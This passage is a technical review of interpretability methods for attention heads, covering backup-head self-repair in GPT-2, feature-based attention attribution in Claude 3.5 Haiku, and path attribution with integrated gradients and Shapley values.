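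The response also depends on which heads are missing. Gong and colleagues ranked the remaining heads by how much the effect of ablating each one grows once the name movers are removed. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best of the attribution methods they applied to the intact model. Ranking heads by how strongly their output size correlates with that of the name movers in the intact model did almost as well, at 93 per cent. They then removed other sets of three heads, chosen from 5,000 random sets to match the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. With these sets, the figure for the ablation ranking fell to 40 per cent, slightly worse than chance.

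The eight backups don't all behave alike. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues noised the three name movers, the effect of L10H2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2, which harms the intact model by 0.36, began to help by 0.24. But the effects of L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 changed by at most 0.02, although all three have a negative INT. The way the backups were originally selected may explain some of these differences. Kevin Wang and colleagues put eight heads in the group because their effects exceeded 2 per cent after the name movers were removed, a cut-off they called arbitrary.

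L9H0 never receives the name movers' output, because two of them are in its own layer and the third is in the next. Ablating them therefore can't change L9H0's output, which explains the result for this head. If L9H0 matters more after the ablation, the cause must be in later layers or the final normalisation.

The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Gong and colleagues used zeros where Vaidvanathan and colleagues used outputs from a corrupted prompt, and a few strongly responding heads can raise the contribution of the whole group. Only four of the eight known backup heads are among the top eight in Gong and colleagues' ranking.

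There is no sharp line between backup behaviour and composition. A layer-10 head can respond to the loss of L9H9 only if the change reaches its queries, keys or values, directly or through an MLP. Some self-repair may therefore be query composition, with the name movers normally keeping the backup head's attention elsewhere. Holding a head's whole output fixed shows that its response matters, but not which of its inputs caused the response.

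Evidence from other tasks is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their ranking with measured repair in twelve further cases, covering four kinds of head. The correlation averaged only 0.12, though it was positive in eleven cases.

### Adding heads instead of removing them

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, took ten heads from the IOI circuit and tested all 1,024 ways of keeping some and replacing the others with their average outputs. For each pair, they compared the gain from adding both heads with the sum of the gains from adding each one alone, and repeated this for all 256 ways of keeping or replacing the other eight. The largest excess is the pair's synergy, and the largest shortfall is its redundancy.

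Synergy has the opposite sign to xINT, because it compares gains from adding heads instead of losses from removing them. Two heads in a chain, like the two composed parts in the earlier example with an attention score of 9, count as synergistic but have a negative xINT.

| Groups of the two heads | Pairs | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
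| Induction and previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

The strong synergy between induction and S-inhibition heads agrees with the pairwise ablations of Vaidvanathan and colleagues, in which the strongest interaction between such heads also involved L5H5. The redundancy between duplicate-token and induction heads makes sense because either type can provide information about the repeated name.

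Each figure is a maximum over contexts, so one unusual combination of ablated heads can determine it. A pair can have both high synergy and high redundancy, as the name movers do. Aghilar and colleagues describe pairs within a group as dominated by redundancy, but in the table, pairs of name movers and pairs of S-inhibition heads both have more synergy than redundancy. In an extension to 26 heads, redundancy slightly exceeds synergy for both name movers (0.236 against 0.203) and S-inhibition heads (0.158 against 0.148), and the average synergy between duplicate-token and induction heads is 0.198. Their list of 26 differs from that of Vaidvanathan and colleagues by three heads. Synergy between induction and S-inhibition heads is the finding that changes least with the choice of heads.

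### Which experiments isolate query and key composition

The measurements differ in how much of the model can respond to the intervention.

| Experiment | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Adhikari: first head removed from queries, keys or values | Each kind of composition separately |
| Gong and colleagues: normalisation factors fixed | The contribution of normalisation |
| Gong and colleagues: backup heads held at their intact outputs | Repair by those eight heads, whatever causes it |
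| Vaidvanathan and colleagues: INT and xINT | No single source |
| Aghilar and colleagues: synergy and redundancy | No single source |

The only experiment here that isolates query and key composition uses a two-head model and six-token sequences. Adhikari cautions that longer or more varied sequences might need a mechanism closer to GPT-2's. The GPT-2 results show large interactions between heads, but not what share of them passes through queries and keys. Repeating each ablation with attention patterns frozen and comparing the results could give an estimate of that share, though the estimate would still include changes that reach the queries and keys through MLPs.

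### Prompt design and an unusually tidy circuit

Vaidvanathan and colleagues stress that their figures depend on the corrupted prompts. Kevin Wang and colleagues designed the prompts with three different names to reveal how the model detects a repeated name. Swapping the two names instead makes INT almost disappear, and a ranking by NIE then leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26. With three different names, the same ranking puts L5H5 second. This is probably because swapping the names leaves a repeated name in the same place, so the output of heads that encode its position changes little. A researcher using only swapped names would find small interactions and might conclude that the induction heads play no part in the task.

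The circuit's heads also fall into groups with unusually distinct functions. Researchers had identified these groups by ablating heads in many combinations before anyone measured INT, so Vaidvanathan and colleagues could check whether the sign of INT matched a known role. They warn that other models or tasks may not have such groups. Where many heads share several functions, the interaction between any two of them would mix different relationships, and its sign would be hard to interpret.

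## Explaining attention scores by pairs of features

In a large model, the expansions of the logits and the attention scores are both hard to read when their terms are whole heads. Recent methods keep both expansions but use smaller units called features. A feature is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to something recognisable, such as "the name of an aunt or uncle". Paths with frozen attention patterns then describe what the heads move, and pairs of features explain why each head attends where it does.

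### Attribution graphs and the missing half

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced attribution graphs built from features. A graph covers one prompt and shows how features influence each other and the logits. The researchers first train a transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLPs using a large dictionary of features, of which only about a hundred are active at each token. They then freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors, which makes everything between two features linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

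a_s w_(s→t),

where a_s is the activation of s and w_(s→t) is a sum over all routes from s to t through OV matrices and the residual stream. The input to each feature is the sum of its incoming edges.

Ameisen and colleagues give Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completes with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from features on the first "Sally" to the logit of "Sally", but it doesn't show why the heads attended to that token. They acknowledge that earlier work on two-layer models could already explain this, so their method might even count as a regression.

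Frozen attention patterns can also make a token look unimportant. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph shows almost no influence from "National" on the answer. The researchers suspect that "National" acts mainly through the attention patterns.

They report many cases where the omission makes the graphs "essentially useless". Attention patterns were not crucial in most of their published case studies, so we can't use the success of those studies to estimate how common the problem is.

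### Multiplying out a score

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added an account of the attention scores four months later. Their QK attributions explain the score that one head gives to one pair of positions:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, splits the residual vectors at both positions. Each vector becomes Σ_m a_m f_m plus a constant bias and an error, where f_m is the direction of feature m and a_m is its activation.
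2. Multiplying out x_iᵀ W_QK x_j gives one term for each pair of a query-side and a key-side feature, along with terms that contain a bias or an error.
3. The researchers rank the terms by size and read the top pairs.

The main part of the score is

Σ_m Σ_n a_m a′_n (f_mᵀ W_QK f_n),

where a_m is an activation at the destination and a′_n one at the source. As *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out, the part in brackets comes from the weights alone, and the activations on a given prompt determine how much it counts.

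This is the earlier score expansion with features in place of head outputs. Once normalisation is replaced by a linear approximation, the terms add up exactly to the score. In models with rotary position embeddings, the matrix between the two vectors depends on their positions. If a hundred features are active at each position, one score has 10,000 feature pairs, so the method is useful only when a few pairs account for most of the score.

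### Which heads to explain

QK attributions explain the scores of a given head, but a large model has many heads, and most are irrelevant to any particular edge of a graph. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate how much of each edge passes through each head. For features s and t in adjacent layers, the part of the edge that passes through attention is

Σ_h a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_OV^h v_s) A^h_ts,

where v_s and v_t are the features' directions and A^h_ts is the attention that head h pays from the position of t to the position of s. Each term of the sum is a head loading. The loadings identify the heads that matter for an edge, and QK attributions then explain why those heads have large values of A^h_ts.

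The formula works because the two features are only one layer apart. Between features several layers apart, information can also travel through chains of heads. With twelve heads per layer, there are 371,293 routes across five layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid these chains by reading the features at every layer. A virtual head then appears as two edges with features in between, rather than one of many routes within a single edge.

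The drawback of this choice is that edges between residual-stream features also include the effect of an MLP, which is not linear, so they may describe the model's behaviour only close to the given prompt. One alternative is a multitoken transcoder, which imitates an attention layer. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, each of its features has its own fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. Kamath and colleagues tried such replacements but found that errors accumulated across layers. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University nevertheless uses interpretable attention nodes alongside transcoders, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* makes the resulting graphs available for Qwen3-1.7B.

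### Aunt Sally

Kamath and colleagues used the new method to re-examine the "Aunt Sally" prompt. A small set of heads carries the "Sally" features to the second "Aunt". The top feature pairs in these heads' attention scores suggest two overlapping preferences, one for any name and one for the names of aunts and uncles.

Information about "Aunt" must first reach "Sally", as in the two-layer induction circuit. The heads that move it have high attention scores mainly because "first name" features at "Sally" interact with "title preceding name" features at "Aunt". These heads differ from one that simply attends one position back. Kamath and colleagues did not study position here, although it presumably matters when a text has several names with titles.

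To test the explanation, they chose the heads with high loadings between "Sally" and the second "Aunt", roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. In these heads, they scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the features entered the attention scores, so the heads could still copy "Sally" if they attended to it. This stopped induction completely, and Haiku predicted generic names for aunts instead.

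The researchers suspect they had to change so many heads because other heads compensate. When one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head may start attending to it. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they were not steering, they needed to steer fewer than half as many heads for the same effect.

The GPT-2 experiments held a backup head's whole output fixed, which blocks every kind of response. Freezing only the attention pattern, as in this comparison, still lets a head copy changed values, so much of the compensation in Haiku seems to depend on heads changing where they attend. Freezing also makes induction harder to stop, because it preserves the attention of any unsteered head that would otherwise have attended less to "Sally". Since steering fewer heads was still enough to stop induction, the effect of blocking compensation must have been larger.

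The result doesn't show whether earlier heads changed the later queries and keys directly or through MLPs. It is also a count of heads on one prompt, not a measure of how much of the behaviour they restored. Kamath and colleagues left a fuller study for later.

### Other cases in Haiku

Haiku answers "B" (1945) to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The relevant heads have a general tendency to attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, which is stronger when query-side features indicate that a multiple-choice answer is due. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to another option, and report that the experiments validated the mechanism. They could not fully explain how the features became active at "1945", because error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens.

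For antonyms, the evidence comes from both the query and the key. Haiku completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand". Suppressing "opposite" features in the queries made it predict synonyms of "small", and suppressing "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but weaker effect. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives a comparable explanation for a model post-trained to have sparser attention. In that model, features related to "large" and "opposite" help determine the attention, and the heads' OV matrices turn "large" into "small".

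The clearest case for tracking individual heads is a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. Haiku answers "Yes", and it answers "No" if "red" replaces "yellow". In both cases, features on "banana" feed the features that lead to the answer, and these inputs don't make clear why the answers differ. They differ because one group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another group does so when it doesn't. In the "yellow" prompt, Kamath and colleagues suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of both groups. This moved attention from the first group to the second and changed the answer to "No". A graph that freezes attention patterns and adds all heads together would not show this mechanism.

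Feature pairs can also help trace an attention score to an earlier head. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) studied a Haiku head that attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" in a text about a trip to Zambia. The top pair combined an Ivory Coast feature in the query with a Zambian feature in the key. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written the Zambian feature at "a", so this is K-composition, as in the two-layer models.

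The head seems to favour places that don't belong together. In 98 per cent of 185 test sentences that named a country, some of its cities and one foreign city, the country's name attended most to the foreign city. In the original text, replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the attention on "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. Replacing it with each of the other 51 African countries gave a median of 0.27, so the mismatch has an effect, but most of the original attention depended on something more specific to Ivory Coast.

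### What a list of pairs leaves out

A list of feature pairs explains a score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of competing positions. Suppose a head can attend to "Sally", "Bob" and eight other tokens, and two feature pairs make up all the scores:

| Feature pair | Added to "Sally" | Added to "Bob" | Added to each other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Expecting a name" with "name" | 5 | 5 | 0 |
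| "Aunt" with "name of an aunt" | 3 | 0 | 0 |

"Sally" gets 0.95 of the attention. The first pair contributes 5 to the score for "Sally", more than any other pair. But removing the first pair from every token's score leaves "Sally" with 0.69 of the attention, while removing the second leaves it with 0.49. The first pair matters less because it separates names from other tokens but doesn't separate "Sally" from "Bob".

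Kamath and colleagues have attributions for every position, including negative ones, but no automatic way to find which competing positions matter. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could attend to A if it is present and otherwise to B, by giving A a higher score. Studying one pair of positions at a time, as they do, would not reveal such a rule.

Lists of feature pairs for individual examples may also fail to show the general rule a head follows. Luger and colleagues found a head that links the two tokens into which Haiku splits a year, such as "1" and "776". The feature pairs suggested that it would do this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

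The pairs are not independent causes. Changing a feature in a hundred pairs affects all of them, and several features may come from the same earlier head. Ranking the terms by size doesn't show which ones share a factor and would disappear together, as in the earlier example with a score of 9.

How much this matters depends on which pairs of features contribute most to the score. When Haiku completes a second "Aunt Mary" with "Sue", "Mary" features in the query interact with "token after 'Mary'" features in the key, and "name of aunt or uncle" features in the query interact with the same kind of features in the key. The cross terms between these two groups are weak, so removing the "Mary" features from the query should leave the aunt-or-uncle interaction largely intact, unless the removal also changes the aunt-or-uncle features. Kamath and colleagues warn that this account is greatly simplified,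 since several other interactions also contribute.

### Other ways to take a score apart

QK attributions depend on a feature dictionary, which must be trained and leaves errors. Three methods from 2026 do not need one. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues introduced contrastive covariance in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* uses ACC++, which ranks upstream contributions by their effect on the attention weight. Chen, van Stein and Plaat introduced UNPACK in *Every Component is a Lookup*.

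| Method | What it decomposes | What researchers must supply | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK attributions | The vectors at both positions, into features | A feature dictionary | Changing features in queries or keys and running the model |
| Contrastive covariance | A head's queries and keys, into small subspaces | The features to look for | Swapping parts of two keys and measuring attention |
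| ACC++ | Earlier components' outputs, along the head's own directions | An attention threshold | Removing pieces until attention falls below the threshold |
| UNPACK | Credit for a logit, through queries, keys and values | Fixed shares for the three routes | Comparison with the known IOI circuit |

**Contrastive covariance.** The method starts with a feature that the researcher wants to find. For each query q, it takes one key that matches the query on this feature and another that doesn't, with everything else kept as similar as possible. It then calculates

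ΔC = E[q kᵀ | match] − E[q kᵀ | mismatch],

where E is the average over many examples. Interactions that don't depend on the match cancel out, and the principal directions of ΔC show where the queries and keys encode the feature.

Lee and colleagues first trained a single head on a task with two known hidden variables. When the head had enough dimensions for both variables, the method recovered the number of dimensions of each. Swapping the relevant parts of two keys moved all the attention from the correct token to the other one. When the variables needed more dimensions than the head had, the head compressed them together and the method no longer recovered them correctly.

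The results in Llama 3.1-8B are less complete. Some heads pick out items of a requested category, such as fruits, from a list. Swapping the parts of the keys that encode the category moved some but not all of the attention, and much more than swapping random parts of the same size. In another task, where the model has to recall which box contains an object, the heads used both the object's identity and its place in the order. Swapping both moved most of the attention.

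Lee and colleagues also split each score into a part for order, a part for identity and an unexplained remainder. The explicit remainder is a strength. However, if the order and identity subspaces overlap, the method assigns the shared part to whichever one is removed first. Its main drawback is that it finds only features a researcher thinks to look for.

**ACC++.** This method takes its directions from the head's own weights. A singular value decomposition writes W_QK as Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ, so the score becomes

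Σ_k σ_k (x_iᵀ u_k)(v_kᵀ x_j).

Each query direction u_k interacts with only one key direction v_k, so an attention score in a GPT-2 head is a sum of at most 64 products. ACC++ splits these products further by the earlier component that wrote each part. It analyses the query with the keys held fixed and the keys with the query held fixed. This keeps the number of candidates manageable but doesn't measure how changing one side alters the effect of the other.

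The approach assumes that a head's singular directions correspond to meaningful features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) offers some support. In a toy model, attention split into a few large terms only when the two tokens contained at least one relevant pair of features. In the Pythia heads the paper examined, the split generally became sparser during training. But a model's features don't have to be at right angles to each other, as singular directions always are.

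To check whether the signals were meaningful, the researchers had a language model describe each one (a signal is one component writing in one direction) and then tested whether the description fitted the signal's strongest examples better than random ones. It did for 63 per cent of signals in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B. The test is a fairly low bar, and the researchers present it as a way to distinguish signals from noise, not as a measure of how good the descriptions are.

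The signals add to what is known about the IOI circuit. In GPT-2 small, the name mover L9H9 receives markedly different signals depending on the order of the two names, a difference that averaging over both orders would hide. When the correct name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly … Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. When the correct name comes first, the signals are more general cues about sentence structure.

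Removing signals until an attention weight drops below the threshold shows that the signals control that weight, but not that the weight matters for the answer. The researchers also ablated some of the signals and found that this often affected the model's performance on IOI. However, ACC++ does not trace what caused an MLP to write a signal.

The third method, UNPACK, works backwards from a logit. It divides each component's contribution among the positions and earlier components that produced it, and repeats this until all the credit reaches the input tokens. One version follows only keys, and another follows queries, keys and values with a fixed weight of one third each. On 100 IOI prompts, the best configuration of the keys-only version gave the correct name the most credit 21 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the best configuration of the other version. This is good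 evidence that following only keys misses important routes.

Chen and colleagues also looked for the connections that Kevin Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small. They ranked earlier heads separately for each route:

| Connection | Expected route | Found by that route | Found by another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads to name movers | Queries | 100% | 48% (keys) |
| Induction heads to S-inhibition heads | Values | 96% | 93% (keys) |
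| Previous-token heads to induction heads | Keys | 98% | 88% (values) |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the method recovers the specific route of each connection. The first row supports this well, but the other two distinguish the routes much less clearly. Rankings within one route can't show which route matters more, and neither can the equal weights, because the researchers set them in advance.

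Chen and colleagues state that UNPACK describes what a model computed on a given input, not what it would compute after a change. UNPACK would therefore not show the compensation in Haiku, where the unsteered heads changed their attention only in response to the intervention.

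## Dividing the output among paths when attention is free to change

Chen and colleagues set the shares of credit in advance, which lets UNPACK divide it equally between queries, keys and values. Freezing the attention patterns also fixes the shares, by giving all the credit to the values. *Playing the network backward* (2026) freezes the patterns and presents this as an assumption about what one wants to explain, not as a theorem about queries and keys. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) instead calculate the shares from the model's gradients without freezing anything, and their path scores still add up to the change in the output.

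### Gradients along a path

The method builds on integrated gradients, a way of dividing a model's output y among its inputs. One chooses a baseline input x′, such as a black image or zeros in place of the token vectors, and moves in a straight line from there to the actual input x:

x(α) = x′ + α(x − x′), with α going from 0 to 1.

At each small step, one multiplies the change in an input by the gradient of the output with respect to that input. Adding up the steps gives input i the share

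(x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂x_i) dα.

At every α, these terms sum to dy/dα, so the shares add up to y(x) − y(x′). Researchers call this property completeness.

To get from inputs to paths, Liu and colleagues apply the chain rule. The gradient from an input to the output is a sum over all routes between them, and each route contributes the product of the derivatives along it. Moving the sum outside the integral gives each path its own score. For a path from an input u_0 through units u_1, u_2 and so on to the output u_L, the score is

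C_p = ∫₀¹ (∂u_L/∂u_(L−1)) … (∂u_1/∂u_0) (du_0/dα) dα.

Each derivative is evaluated at the current α, so the attention patterns can change as α changes. If the patterns were frozen, the derivatives in an attention-only model would be constant, and C_p would be the path's ordinary term in the expansion of the logits, applied to x − x′.

Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) had already defined an equivalent score for recurrent networks in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) then applied it to a transformer in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* and found that the strongest routes bypassed the attention heads about three times out of four. Liu and colleagues add a guarantee that the scores sum correctly at every level of detail. The scores of all paths through a head add up to the head's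 score, and the scores of all the parallel routes across a layer add up to the whole output change.

### One third each

Suppose that a head without softmax has a query, a key and a value that are single numbers, and that its output is their product, qkv. If all three grow in proportion from zero, the output at α is α³qkv. The share of the query's route is

∫₀¹ q (αk)(αv) dα = qkv ∫₀¹ α² dα = qkv/3,

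and the other two routes get the same. With the numbers 2, 3 and 4, the output is 24 and each route gets 8.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three numbers to show the effect of removal. Setting any one factor to zero reduces the output from 24 to 0, so the three removal effects add up to 72, and none of them is 8.

The equal split comes from growing all three factors together, along a straight line from the baseline to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) points out that there are many other routes, and that each gives a different attribution. If the query and key grow first, the output stays at zero until the value starts to grow, so the value gets all 24. If the query grows last, the query gets all 24. Both splits are complete because they sum to the full output of 24. Choosing the straight line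 because it treats the factors symmetrically is a sensible convention, but the resulting equal split is not a finding about the model.

AttnLRP, which passes credit backwards through a transformer, instead splits the credit for every product of two factors equally between them, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains. If the program computes (qk)v, the value gets 12 and the query and key get 6 each. If it computes q(kv), the query gets 12. You et al. object that two ways of computing the same function should not receive different explanations. Integrated gradients avoid this problem.

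In deeper models, the shares also depend on how each factor is computed. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that integrated gradients divide a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. Suppose a first-layer head without softmax supplies the key of a second-layer head, while the query and value come from the embeddings. The key then grows as α³ and the product of all three as α⁵. The key's route therefore gets three fifths and the other two get one fifth each, although removing any of the three would reduce the product to zero.

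Experiments by You and colleagues tested how well such scores predict the effect of removing an input. In a small image classifier with softmax-free attention, the correlation between integrated gradients and the effect of removing each pixel was −0.37. In BERT, a language model they had trained to classify the sentiment of texts, the correlation for removing single words was −0.05 on one dataset and 0.00 on another. A method that held the attention patterns fixed did better, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.26. These experiments scored inputs, not internal paths, but the path scores of Liu and colleagues add up to exactly these input scores.

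### Four paths through a small network

Liu and colleagues illustrate their method with a network that computes d = a + b − ab. Each input has a direct path to d and another through a unit c, which multiplies a by b. They call this function a continuous exclusive-or, but for inputs of 0 and 1 it is OR, since it gives 1 when both inputs are 1. The table compares the path scores, computed with a baseline of zero, to the results of two kinds of path patching. One removes a single path from the full network, and the other restores a single path after removing them all.

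| Path | Path score | Remove only this path | Keep only this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → d | a | a | a |
| a → c → d | −ab/2 | −ab | 0 |
| b → c → d | −ab/2 | −ab | 0 |
| b → d | b | b | b |
| Sum | a + b − ab | a + b − 2ab | a + b |

Removal counts the product twice, restoration leaves it out, and the path scores count it once by giving each path half. These halves are also the paths' Shapley values. A Shapley value, from game theory, is the average gain from adding a part, taken over every possible order of adding the parts. Liu and colleagues note that path scores and Shapley values agree whenever the output is linear in each path's copy of the input separately, as it is here.

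A complete division of the output among paths can still mislead about the effect of ablation. Let a = 1 and b = 2, so that d = 1. The two paths from a have scores of 1 and −1, so a's total is zero. But setting a to zero raises d from 1 to 2. The individual path scores show that a has two opposing effects, which its total hides, but they don't give the size of the change in d.

### A budget for the induction circuit

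In the worked induction example, the previous-token head and the copying term together give B a logit of 4.89. There are two orders in which to add them:

- If the previous-token head comes first, it gains 0 and copying then gains 4.89.
- If copying comes first, it gains 0.50 and the previous-token head then gains 4.39.

Averaging assigns about 2.2 to the previous-token head and about 2.7 to the copying term, for a total of 4.89. The 2.2 is halfway between the results of two experiments, one in which the head has no effect and one in which it accounts for almost all of the total. Neither the 2.2 nor the 2.7 is itself the effect of an experiment on the circuit.

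The previous-token head's share also depends on what one counts as a part. The match needs the query from the second A as well. If that query is counted as a third part, the three parts split the 4.39 that none of them can produce alone, and the head's share falls to 1.46.

Integrated gradients give a slightly different answer. Let the query, the key and the copied content all grow in proportion to α, while the previous-token head's own pattern stays fixed because it depends only on position. The score for B is then 6α², its attention weight is

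A(α) = exp(6α²) / (exp(6α²) + 9),

and the logit is 5α × A(α). The copying route gets 5 ∫ A(α) dα, or 2.21, and the query and key routes divide the remaining 2.68 equally.

| Method | Previous-token head | Query | Copying | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one part | 4.39 | 4.39 | 4.89 | 13.67 |
| Add one part to nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shapley, three parts | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.96 | 4.89 |
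| Integrated gradients | 1.34 | 1.34 | 2.21 | 4.89 |

The two complete methods disagree because the softmax is not linear in the score. Integrated gradients avoid the saturation problem because they include points on the line where the attention is still rising.

The baseline matters more than the choice between these two methods. When the two parts are a component and its bypass, the component's Shapley value is the average of its noising and denoising effects. For the previous-token head, this average is 2.2 when the corrupted prompt is C B … D, 4.39 when it is C B … A, and 0 when it is C B … C, because the two effects cancel.

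### Pairs of heads in a vision transformer

Liu and colleagues applied their method to ViT-B/16, an image-classification transformer with twelve attention heads in each block. For two chosen blocks, they sorted the paths by whether they went through a head in both blocks, only one or neither. They used the average image of ImageNet, the model's training set, as the baseline and the logit of the correct class as the output.

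For 50 images of pill bottles, paths through a head in both block 3 and block 9 contributed little compared with paths through a head in only one of these blocks. But this small total included positive and negative contributions from different pairs of heads. The main patterns among these pairs varied between images of the same class and sometimes reversed sign.

The division also depended on which pair of blocks was considered. For blocks 1 and 5, and for blocks 5 and 10, the largest part of the output went through a head in block 5 only. For blocks 1 and 10, nearly all of it bypassed the heads in both blocks.

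These results are consistent with the small effect of virtual heads in Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model, but they cover more than virtual heads. The gradient through a head includes its queries, keys and values, and Liu and colleagues report each head as a whole. A pair's score therefore doesn't show whether one head changes what the other copies or where it attends. The same definition could be used to calculate separate scores for queries, keys and values.

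A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, so the path scores add up only approximately to the true output change. For the pill bottles, their sum was off by 1.8 per cent with 128 steps, 0.9 per cent with 256 and 0.2 per cent with 512. With 512 steps, the error for three other classes ranged from 0.05 to 1.1 per cent. Individual pairs could still have larger errors that cancel in the total.

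Liu and colleagues checked individual paths, and the effect of the baseline, in a small handwritten-digit classifier without attention. The strongest paths were mostly the same for black, grey, white and average-image baselines, with an overlap generally above 80 per cent. On a few images, nearly all the paths through the neuron they studied changed sign between two baselines, because the neuron's activity on the image was higher than on one baseline and lower than on the other. These baselines all represent the absence of a digit. Two corrupted prompts can differ much more, as the induction example shows.

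In the same classifier, the path scores closely followed the effects of patching each path in about 3,000 different contexts. That is encouraging, but such networks are piecewise linear, and their paths don't multiply one another as queries, keys and values do. Liu and colleagues also argue that patching can push a network outside its normal operating range, and that small steps avoid this. But the steps have a similar problem, because language models aren't trained on half-strength token vectors.

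Liu and colleagues find the strongest paths without scoring them all by extending partial paths one layer at a time. For each partial path, their search calculates an upper limit on the score of any complete path that begins that way, and it always extends the partial path with the highest limit. Once a complete path scores at least as high as every remaining limit, no undiscovered path can score higher. On a laptop, the search found the 100,000 strongest of about 10²⁸ paths through a twelve-layer digit classifier in 11 minutes. However, it is not guaranteed to be fast, and for single neurons in GPT-2 small, one table of derivatives between two layers would take 2.5 terabytes. Lu, Wang and colleagues' greedy search on BERT takes less computation but can miss strong paths.

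### A complete budget or separate interactions

The best argument for complete scores is that they put every level of a network on one scale. Liu and colleagues found a neuron in the digit classifier that was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the logit for 3. The 16,384 paths leading from it had large positive and negative scores that nearly cancelled. Removal effects can't be added up this way, because their sum counts shared effects more than once.

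Aghilar and colleagues object to describing an interaction with a single number. Their example is a function of three random bits that gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Knowing one or two of the bits doesn't help predict the output, but all three together determine it. Some standard scores for pairs of inputs are zero here, and others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of 1/4 or −1/4. They instead report three numbers for each part: uniqueness, which is its smallest gain in any context; redundancy, the amount by which its gain alone exceeds that minimum; and synergy, the amount by which its largest gain exceeds its gain alone.

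For the previous-token head in the two-part example, the three numbers are 0, 0 and 4.39. For the copying term they are 0.50, 0 and 4.39. The mutual dependence is obvious from these numbers but not from 2.2 and 2.7. However, they no longer add up to the total, since 4.39 appears twice. Aghilar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers one minimal example and is not a general impossibility result.

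A complete account can still report interactions separately. Vaidvanathan and colleagues do this with their interaction term, INT. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn do the same for any number of parts. They give each group of parts the effect that remains after subtracting the effects of all smaller groups, and prove that this is the only complete account that satisfies four modest conditions. For the induction circuit, their method assigns 0.50 to copying alone and 4.39 to the previous-token head, query and copying together. Every other group gets zero, including all the pairs, so a search limited to pairs would find no interaction.

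Path scores that add up to the full output require dividing these joint terms among the paths. Shapley values split each term equally among the paths involved, while the split under integrated gradients also depends on the function's form. Keeping the joint terms separate avoids this arbitrary division but soon becomes impractical, since a two-layer model with 169 paths has 14,196 pairs of paths and about 7 × 10⁵⁰ groups of any size.

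Complete scores are useful for comparing how much of an output change passes through different parts of a model, given a baseline and a rule for sharing. Reporting interactions separately is better for finding parts that need each other or replace each other. Averages and shares are poor substitutes for an ablation. For example, the noising and denoising effects of the name mover L9H6 in GPT-2 small average 0.31, which suggests that the head is mildly helpful, but corrupting it in the clean run improves the result.

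*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general reason for caution. It proves that for many kinds of model, including neural networks, attribution methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring the model's behavior. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each. The paper recommends defining a concrete task first, because running the model repeatedly can then work better than many complex attribution methods. The theorems concern input features, so they apply to the input totals of Complete Path Contribution but not directly to the scores of paths inside the model.
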